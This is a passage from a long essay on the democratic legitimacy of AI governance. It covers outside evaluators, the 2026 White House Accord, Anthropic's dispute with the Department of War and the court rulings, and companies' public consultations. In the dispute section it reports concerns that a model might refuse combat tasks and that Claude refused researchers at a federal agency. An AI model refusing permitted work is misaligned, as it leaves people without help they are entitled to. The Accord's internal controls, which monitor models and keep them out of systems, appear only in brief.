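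Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

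Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued before METR's team started that it could not be a meaningful check. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought METR had too few people for the job, and pointed out that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. METR can publish a report, but a bank supervisor works for an agency that can restrict the bank's business, and the bank can't ask the supervisor to leave.

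Anthropic admits that the comparison with banking is imperfect, according to Clubic. The evaluators still address the weakness that Buchanan and Keohane considered most telling, because they are outside experts who can inspect the company. If METR reported that Anthropic's managers had ignored a serious warning, customers, legislators and California's attorney general could use the information. Such a report could hasten a law, but a reassuring one from a small team could delay it by persuading Congress that nobody else needed to inspect the company.

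### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The document is one page long. Crowell & Moring lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to adopt:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from getting into systems they should not enter;
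- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes faults;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditor and the internal team.

OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees on safety, so part of what they promised already existed. A safety committee is a bigger change for a company without one, but the committee's independence depends on who can dismiss the directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace them.

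The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". The Accord's text says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". This is the best evidence that company safeguards can become a reason to postpone legislation, because a government that could have proposed a law endorsed internal committees and auditors instead. The trust and the Foundation did not cause that choice, but they helped make it look reasonable, since two of the six companies could point to oversight bodies they already had.

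The administration still pursued some enforcement. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Trump created a task force whose work includes studying how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Ferguson also warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

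Voluntary cooperation also carries legal risk. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and set standards, and Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Customers can complain of a cartel if competitors agree among themselves to delay their products, but not if Congress orders all of them to delay. Companies that sincerely want to slow down together therefore have a strong reason to want a statute.

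On December 3, administration officials met the six companies to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for the internal controls by December 31. They committed to having minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then. The auditors may start work a month before the standards exist. The published milestones don't specify what happens to a company that misses one.

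### What Congress may do next

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. This is some evidence of public demand for legislation, but the poll result combines voters worried about electricity bills with those worried about cyberattacks, and it doesn't show what law they want.

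The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

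On November 19, Trahan published an outline that changes this to a federal floor, Broadband Breakfast reported. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but a state with a 30-day deadline would have to follow the federal rule. According to Lau and colleagues, her new version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes.

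At a debate in Washington on December 1, Matt Schruers, the head of the computer industry association, argued for a single national approach because, he said, conflicting state rules are especially hard on small firms. Fiefia replied that states had acted because Congress had not. He objected to a proposal to block state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

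Federal minimum standards with audits, as described so far, would only partly fill the gap that the guardians are supposed to fill. Auditors would check a company's work, but the company would still decide whether to release the model. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Anthropic's draft would allow that only through a judge, and only above its thresholds for death and damage. If Congress takes up the stronger version in 2027, the two companies will have to decide whether to support a law that would let a public official overrule their boards.

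## When an elected government objects

In February 2026, public officials tried to overrule Anthropic without a new law. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to drop two restrictions on how the military could use Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut it off from federal business. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, justified this by saying that nobody elected the executives who were deciding, a charge that consumer groups and political theorists also make.

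### The contract and the two exceptions

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in one of the two resulting lawsuits. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the defence department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

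The military's terms were looser than an ordinary customer's. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them because it could neither see what the military asked Claude nor shut the model down.

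In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, exchanged draft terms from December to March.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). So the two sides were mainly arguing about whether a supplier could prohibit those uses in the contract.

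### From ultimatum to blacklist

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept its terms. If the company refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin's order takes this account from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government didn't dispute it.

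In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) answered that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this meant that a company selling boots to the army could not use Claude for its accounts. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close here".

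### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. Two law-firm briefings explain the split: Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The D.C. Circuit is a federal appeals court in Washington.

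| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Judge Lin in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one, September 25 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Skipped procedures | Serious errors | Harmless errors |
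| Result | Lin struck down the designation and blocked the wider federal ban | The department may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

Lin found that the government's explanation had changed. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no such access, the government argued that a future version might contain hidden faults. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company.

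The D.C. Circuit's two-judge majority thought it reasonable to worry about a model that might refuse to work in combat. Steptoe reports that they cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and a claim by Anthropic that a potential operation would break its terms of use. Lin found similar evidence much weaker. The researchers she described worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and used the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object. Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenting judge on the D.C. Circuit panel, thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

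On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was apparently still pending in early December.

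The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as an enemy. The military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the company signed the White House Accord four days after it lost in Washington.

### What OpenAI accepted

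Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI made its own deal with the department. It announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI expected these limits to hold because it had built them into the contract and the technical design as well as its usage policy, according to AI Spectrum India's *OpenAI signs guardrailed AI deployment agreement with U.S. Department of War*. For example, the models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones.

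On March 2, OpenAI and the Department of War added a clause against domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. OpenAI explained in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the department shared its commitment on surveillance and that OpenAI wanted its principles to be as clear as possible. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

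Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. He said the contracts referred to existing legal authorities and included agreed safety mechanisms. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo, for which he later apologised.

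OpenAI's March clause is hard to reconcile with the government's position. Amodei had complained that officials may lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. If the clause stops officials from analysing such records with OpenAI's models, the department let one company restrict a lawful use three days after it blacklisted another for trying to do the same. If the clause has exceptions that allow this analysis, Amodei had good reason to refuse similar wording.

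### The argument for elected control

Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces. The Senate confirmed Hegseth, and Congress funds the military and can investigate it. Amodei has no comparable mandate. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". After an early ruling in the government's favour, acting attorney general Todd Blanche similarly said military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

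Civilian control of the military means that soldiers follow the lawful policies of whoever wins the election, so this argument doesn't depend on trusting Trump or Hegseth. An arms maker that could choose which wars its missiles were used in would weaken that control. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a moderate version of the case. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

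The best evidence that Anthropic wanted such control concerns a meeting on December 4, 2025. Michael said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a restriction. If so, an officer under attack might have had to wait for an executive to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond the two restrictions. Anthropic said in March that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its exceptions covered only broad areas of use.

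Michael later described broader restrictions, telling CNBC in November that Anthropic wouldn't allow Claude to be used for "battlefield management applications" or weapons development. Neither was among the two restrictions that Lin found the company had insisted on keeping.

### Anthropic's reply

Amodei first answered that a supplier may decline. He called it the department's "prerogative" to choose contractors that suited it better, and he offered to help it move to another one. Thayer and Lin accept most of this. Lin wrote that the department was free to pick another supplier, and Thayer wrote that Anthropic was free to walk away. The disagreement is about whether Anthropic could stay on its own terms and whether the government could punish it for refusing to change them.

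Amodei's second answer was that the law had not caught up with the technology. A record of one shopping trip reveals little about a person, but AI can combine millions of scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Legislators who allowed officials to buy such records may never have considered this. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He thought they might one day be essential, but that current models were too unreliable to control them.

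An outdated law is a good reason for Congress to write a new one, but it doesn't give Amodei the authority to write one himself. Similarly, the lack of a licensing law doesn't give Anthropic's trustees a public mandate. But Amodei needed much less authority to keep his own company out of the work than he would need to write a law.

### Refusing and commanding

Refusing to do something differs from commanding others, because a person who refuses controls only their own actions. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer tightened its distribution to stop prisons from using its products in executions. More than 20 other drug companies had already adopted similar restrictions. The companies made it harder to carry out executions that elected legislatures had authorised, but they didn't abolish the death penalty, and Alabama later began using nitrogen gas instead.

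Anthropic's refusal was of this kind, because the department could use another company's model for whatever the law allowed. Hegseth's order was a command, because it restricted which AI companies military contractors could deal with. Lin made a similar distinction when she decided which free-speech test to apply. A government that ends a contract acts as a customer, but she held that the government in this case had used "sovereign power, not contractual power".

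A company's refusal can still work like a command when the model it sells enforces the restriction itself. An officer can break a contract in an emergency and let lawyers argue about it later, but has no such option if the model won't carry out the instruction. According to Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit's majority relied partly on this point, reasoning that Anthropic's training could limit military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. The department tests each version before using it, which should reveal most refusals, but no test can include every order an officer might give.

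The distinction also explains why this decision is easier to defend than a model release. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra exposed strangers to a risk they hadn't accepted, while Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude for two uses left the department without a tool it had no right to. Trump said the refusal endangered American troops, and losing a good tool could lead to deaths. But the troops are more like the passengers on Nozick's borrowed bus than like a hospital whose records an intruder has stolen.

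A right to refuse gives little protection, however, if the government can ruin anyone who uses it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A smaller company would probably have given in. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the appeals ruling could extend to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

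### An order without a legislature

Winning an election doesn't entitle a president to give any order he likes. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes, and uncertain when Congress is silent.

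Anthropic invoked the steel case against Trump's ban, but the argument failed because Lin held that the company hadn't shown that Trump clearly lacked the constitutional authority to impose it. Jackson's scale is still a useful test of how much democratic authority each of the government's demands had.

Congress has given the department wide power to choose its suppliers, so the decision to buy from OpenAI had a clear mandate. The mandate for the blacklisting was more doubtful because, although Congress passed both supply-chain statutes, it required officials to follow certain steps before excluding a company, and both courts found that officials had skipped some. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department used a rarely invoked statute when it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement.

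The demand for "all lawful uses" is harder to judge because Congress has left many of the relevant questions undecided. The main American rule on autonomous weapons has been a Defense Department directive, which the department can rewrite without a vote, much as an AI company can rewrite its safety framework. Bulk purchases of Americans' data are lawful mainly because no legislature has banned them. An executive branch that demands every use the law doesn't forbid is treating Congress's inaction as permission, as AI companies do when they release their models.

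The president still has a much better claim than Amodei to decide how American soldiers fight. He answers to voters, and Congress can cut off his funds or change the law. But he can issue an executive order without the public contest that Follesdal and Hix considered essential to democracy, in which an opposition can offer an alternative. A vote in Congress to permit or ban AI analysis of purchased data would involve such a contest, and it would greatly weaken Anthropic's argument that the law is out of date.

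### A supplier that nobody can replace

In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine had no real substitute for Starlink, so his refusal helped decide what its navy could do. If Claude were the only model good enough for a vital military task, Anthropic's refusal would be the veto that Hegseth described.

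Legislatures often require railways and electricity companies to serve every customer on regulated terms, because a town with one railway can't switch to another. Congress could impose a similar duty on an irreplaceable AI company, with compensation and a right to appeal. The Defense Production Act might already provide part of this power, though it is unsettled whether it could force a company to remove safeguards. Either route would rest on an act of Congress, which could also limit what officials may demand.

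The department had alternatives to Anthropic in February 2026. It had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. It couldn't replace Claude overnight, as Claude's use in the Iran war suggests, but Amodei offered to keep the models available during the transition. The situation would be different if every leading company refused the same use. OpenAI's red lines already overlap with Anthropic's. If Google and xAI adopted them too, a handful of executives who had each only declined a sale would in effect be setting national weapons policy.

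### The trustees' part

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no documented role in any of this. Lin's account of the negotiations names Amodei and the head of policy, Sarah Heck, but no trustee, and Amodei's public statement doesn't mention the trust. One of the three trustees at the time, Richard Fontaine, ran a defence think tank, so someone probably asked his opinion. The trustees may have advised Amodei privately, but the public record doesn't show whether they influenced the most politically damaging decision Anthropic had made.

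### Critics from opposite directions

Hegseth's complaint sounds much like the consumer group Public Citizen's, but he wanted the president and his appointees to decide, while Public Citizen wants binding rules for the companies. The America First Policy Institute used Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of AI to argue against a rehearing, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

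Anthropic's supporters in court were just as mixed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. These groups could agree that the government shouldn't punish a company for arguing with it, even though several of them would probably disagree about how strictly it should regulate AI.

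Critics of the administration also praised Amodei for "standing on principle", Common Dreams reported. Someone can praise him for this and still object to his deciding which models to release, because refusing to help with surveillance doesn't put strangers at risk. But they must also accept his right to refuse a government they like. Amodei could still decline to sell Claude for a military use that they supported and a future Congress authorised, although he would have to obey if Congress banned the release of a dangerous model.

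## Company experiments in asking the public

A company can give the public a say in its decisions without a new law. Several AI companies have asked people how their models should behave, though none has held the worldwide board election that Sam Altman described in 2016. Whether these consultations reduce the democratic deficit depends on what the companies asked, whom they asked and whether they had to act on the answers. Facebook once went further and gave its users a nominally binding vote.

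### Facebook's user votes

In 2009, after users protested against new terms of service, Facebook promised them a say in future changes. According to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012), Facebook put a proposal to a vote if it drew more than 7,000 substantive comments, and the result was binding if more than 30% of active users took part.

Only 0.32% of Facebook's roughly 200 million users took part in its April 2009 governance vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). About three-quarters of those who voted chose Facebook's proposed new documents, and the company waived its 30% turnout rule and accepted the result. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that researchers had already called the vote "democracy theatre".

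In June 2012, 87% of the 342,632 people who voted on Facebook's proposed changes wanted to keep the existing rules. Facebook applied its 30% turnout threshold, treated the result as advice and adopted the changes anyway, according to the company statement in Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. It had waived the threshold in an earlier vote, when voters agreed with the company.

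That November, Facebook proposed to abolish the votes and put the proposal to a user vote. Users voted 589,141 to 79,731 to keep their right to vote, according to ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012). But a binding result required about 300 million voters, and turnout was just under 0.07%, according to DW's *Facebook in the firing line*, so Facebook ended the votes.

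Manuel Schaeffer, in a commentary on the Oxford Internet Institute's website, blamed the low turnout on the vote's design, though another explanation is that users didn't care. He wrote that Facebook notified only the roughly 2 million people who had "liked" its governance page. Even if all of them had voted, another 298 million would have had to hear about the vote some other way.

A random sample avoids this problem. A thousand people chosen at random can represent a population's opinions to within about three percentage points, and a company can pay them to spend time on the question. Most of the AI companies' experiments have used samples of about this size, though not strictly random ones.

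### Six levels of shared power

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) proposed a scale for how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. They adapted the idea from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Their example is a set of rules on AI persuasion, but the scale also works for decisions about releasing a model.

| Level | What the public process does | Example for a model's release |
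|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | An assembly gives advice, which the company may ignore |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect by default | The company can veto the assembly's release standard only under rules fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must follow the standard if it is feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically and binds | Any model above a certain capability goes to an assembly |
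| L5 | Also decides when and how the public decides | The assembly system can change its own triggers and procedures |

Facebook's rules came close to L4 because 7,000 comments triggered a vote that could bind the company. But users never came near the turnout required to make a vote binding, so the 2012 votes were L1 in practice.

A higher level isn't always better, because a company that binds itself to a badly run process may be bound to a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues also judge a process by its quality, including whether participants are representative and well informed and whether anyone can manipulate the result.

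### OpenAI's grants and its survey

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding what rules AI systems should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law" (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI supplied the list of policy questions and limited the grants to how models behave, although it acknowledged that other matters, such as AI's economic impact, could also benefit from democratic oversight (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

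The grants funded methods, so each team recruited its own participants and OpenAI was not bound by the results. According to Rappler, one team found that discussing AI policy made participants more likely to think the public could help guide AI's behaviour. The critique *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* objected that the experiments had no connection to OpenAI's main release decisions and looked like "market research masquerading as a public good". The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised the programme, was also disappointed, and wrote in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

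In 2025 OpenAI tried a process that could change its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each saw between five and 20 prompts selected by OpenAI, ranked four possible answers to each one and explained their choices, but did not read the Model Spec itself.

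An AI model then ranked the same answers according to its interpretation of the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes. After internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It said public input was less likely to change more fundamental rules.

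The 80% figure measures only agreement with one AI model's interpretation of rules the participants had never seen. OpenAI acknowledged this and other limits. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and participants judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. For example, they did not have to consider children's safety when saying whether they wanted a model to write erotica.

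### Principles from a thousand Americans

Anthropic's experiment had a more measurable effect on a model. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to compare possible responses. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write an alternative. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

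A survey company matched participants to the US adult population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race. The organisers also screened out people who had not heard of generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. They started from 21 examples the organisers had written, submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

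The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything the training method couldn't use, which left 275 statements. They removed one saying that AI should report illegal activity, because a list of principles can't give a model the ability to contact the police. The choice of method therefore limits what the public can ask for.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. The organisers had tried to prevent that by sorting participants into two groups with different voting patterns and multiplying each statement's approval rate in one group by its rate in the other. If one group contains two-thirds of participants and 95% of them like a statement, but only 20% of the other group do, about 70% of all participants like it, yet it scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed strong support in both groups.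 This protects a minority from principles it dislikes, but it also excludes the statements that most divide the two groups.

The resulting list shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. It put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often told the model what to do than what to avoid. Anthropic trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same:

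| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| "Was the moon landing faked?" | Explained why it was real | Refused to answer |

Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the two models. Anthropic's version apparently did slightly better on harmlessness, but the difference was barely significant and the paper labels that score inconsistently. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

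Most of this work remained research. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one clause to train a model it released, and Anthropic's 2024 report on Claude 3 mentions a principle on disability rights that came from the exercise. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from Claude and a few outside experts. The public had no part in it, although Anthropic's experiment had found that public input does not have to make a model less capable.

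### Advisers and very large surveys

In April 2025, during its restructuring, OpenAI appointed a commission of community and philanthropic leaders, including the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, to advise on its nonprofit's future work. The commission consulted charities and community groups and reported in July, and OpenAI then announced a $50 million fund for such organisations. This was the consultation closest to the question of who controls OpenAI, but OpenAI had chosen the commissioners and asked them mainly how the nonprofit could do good. It left the directors and the attorneys general to decide whether the nonprofit should control the company.

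In March 2026, Anthropic published the results of a far larger survey. An AI interviewer had asked 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages what they wanted from AI, whether they had got it and what they feared, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. The sample included only people who already used Claude and had agreed to talk to it, which leaves out many of those who might have most reason to object.

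The *Anthropic Public Record*, published in June, avoided that problem by surveying 51,993 Americans, including people who never use AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this. It also wrote that AI's direction "should not be set only by the companies building it".

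The survey touched on pausing only in general terms. When asked to choose the best ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity, 27% of respondents put slowing development for safety in their top three. A Wall Street Journal poll, cited in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), found that 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. Both results can be accurate, because people may support a pause and still think that making companies pay for harm would do more good. But the gap shows how much power the people who write the questions have over the results.

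Ovadya and colleagues graded Anthropic's constitution exercise and Meta's Community Forums. The other grades here apply their definitions.

| Exercise | Who set the question | Who took part | Effect on the company | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | OpenAI, then each team | Each team's own recruits | No duty to use the results | L1 at most |
| Anthropic constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 1,002 US adults | A research model and one clause in a released model | Arguably L1 |
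| Meta forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | Meta and its partners | More than 1,000 people each time, from several countries | Advice on policies and products | L1 |
| OpenAI nonprofit commission, 2025 | OpenAI | Advisers chosen by OpenAI | Advice on charitable work | L0, as no equal public process decided anything |
| OpenAI Model Spec survey, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Some changes after internal review | L1 |
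| Anthropic interviews and survey, published 2026 | Anthropic | 80,508 users and 51,993 Americans | Research findings, with no duty to act | L1 at most |

None of these exercises asked participants whether to release a particular model, when to halt training or who should control the company.

### What the experiments are good for

An organiser of hundreds of Deliberative Polls, in which a representative group studies a subject and discusses it with experts, wrote for Tech Policy Press that deliberation leaves people better informed and better able to weigh trade-offs. If so, ordinary people may have more to add on technical subjects than the companies' critics sometimes assume. Organisers have an interest in saying that deliberation works, but juries and Ireland's Citizens' Assembly are reasons to take the claim seriously. The assembly's 99 randomly selected members heard months of evidence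 on abortion and recommended legalising it in 2017. About two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the following year.

An assembly is well suited to deciding how much risk to accept in a release, which expertise can't settle. Austin quotes Altman as recently saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Many people may agree, depending on how bad the things are and who suffers them, but OpenAI's survey did not ask people to weigh that trade-off.

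Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies can test such methods faster than governments can, and that public institutions can adopt them later. The software, recruitment methods and published data could help a legislature that wanted to consult people about AI, but the legislature may also ignore what they say. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of a French citizens' convention "without filter", but he later rejected some and the government weakened others.

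### Borrowed legitimacy

Claudia Chwalisz runs DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. In its *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she objects that AI companies choose the agenda, keep the results advisory and use narrow samples, sometimes excluding people who know little about AI. She calls the experiments useful building blocks but asks whether they are a sophisticated way to seek legitimacy, and whether an organisation can commission genuine oversight of itself.

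A company could use public approval of one decision to justify another. If 80% of participants like how a chatbot answers questions about religion, the company has a good reason to keep those answers. It doesn't have a mandate to release a model that can break into hospital computer systems, because it didn't ask participants about that.

Companies can choose to be bound by outside decisions. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues grade at L4, though its broader policy advice is only L1. Meta intended its Community Forums, unlike the board, to represent the public, but gave them only an advisory role. It has shown that binding decisions and public representation are each possible, but has not combined them into a stronger system.

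These experiments improve how the models respond to users and give companies useful information about public opinion. They do very little to reduce the democratic deficit in decisions about dangerous models, because they don't cover those decisions and the companies can ignore the results.

### Assemblies outside the companies

Some proposals would move the process out of the companies' control. A 2023 article in Fortune imagined a global assembly that would set the limits of AI and draw up a bill of rights, with local assemblies to write detailed policies. For a faster start, Landemore would have the companies' chatbots ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft within months. People would then test the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies and a global one could amend or replace it.

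Landemore concedes that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that AI models tend to flatten moral differences between cultures. The companies would also control the tools that summarised everyone's views. She compares the final text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate but their critics can still cite as a standard. This comparison would put the text at L1 for any company, at least at first.

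In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) discuss pausing AI development and compare AI companies and governments to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each would prefer the stag, but may chase a hare if it expects the others to leave. The paper argues that rivals would slow down together if they could trust one another, so they need proof that everyone is complying and a witness they all trust. Evaluators that the companies engage can supply some of the proof, but a rival government has little reason to trust them. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments.

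If this account of the incentives is right, the assembly wouldn't need the power to punish anyone. But a company that believes it can win the race may prefer to compete rather than cooperate, and an assembly with no legal authority couldn't stop it. Governments would also have to let their citizens take part freely, which is doubtful in China.

### Trustees chosen by the public

A more direct remedy would be to change who sits on the bodies that already have power over the companies. Anthropic's trustees, for example, could promise to fill their next vacancy with whomever a public process nominated, since the published rules don't appear to forbid it.

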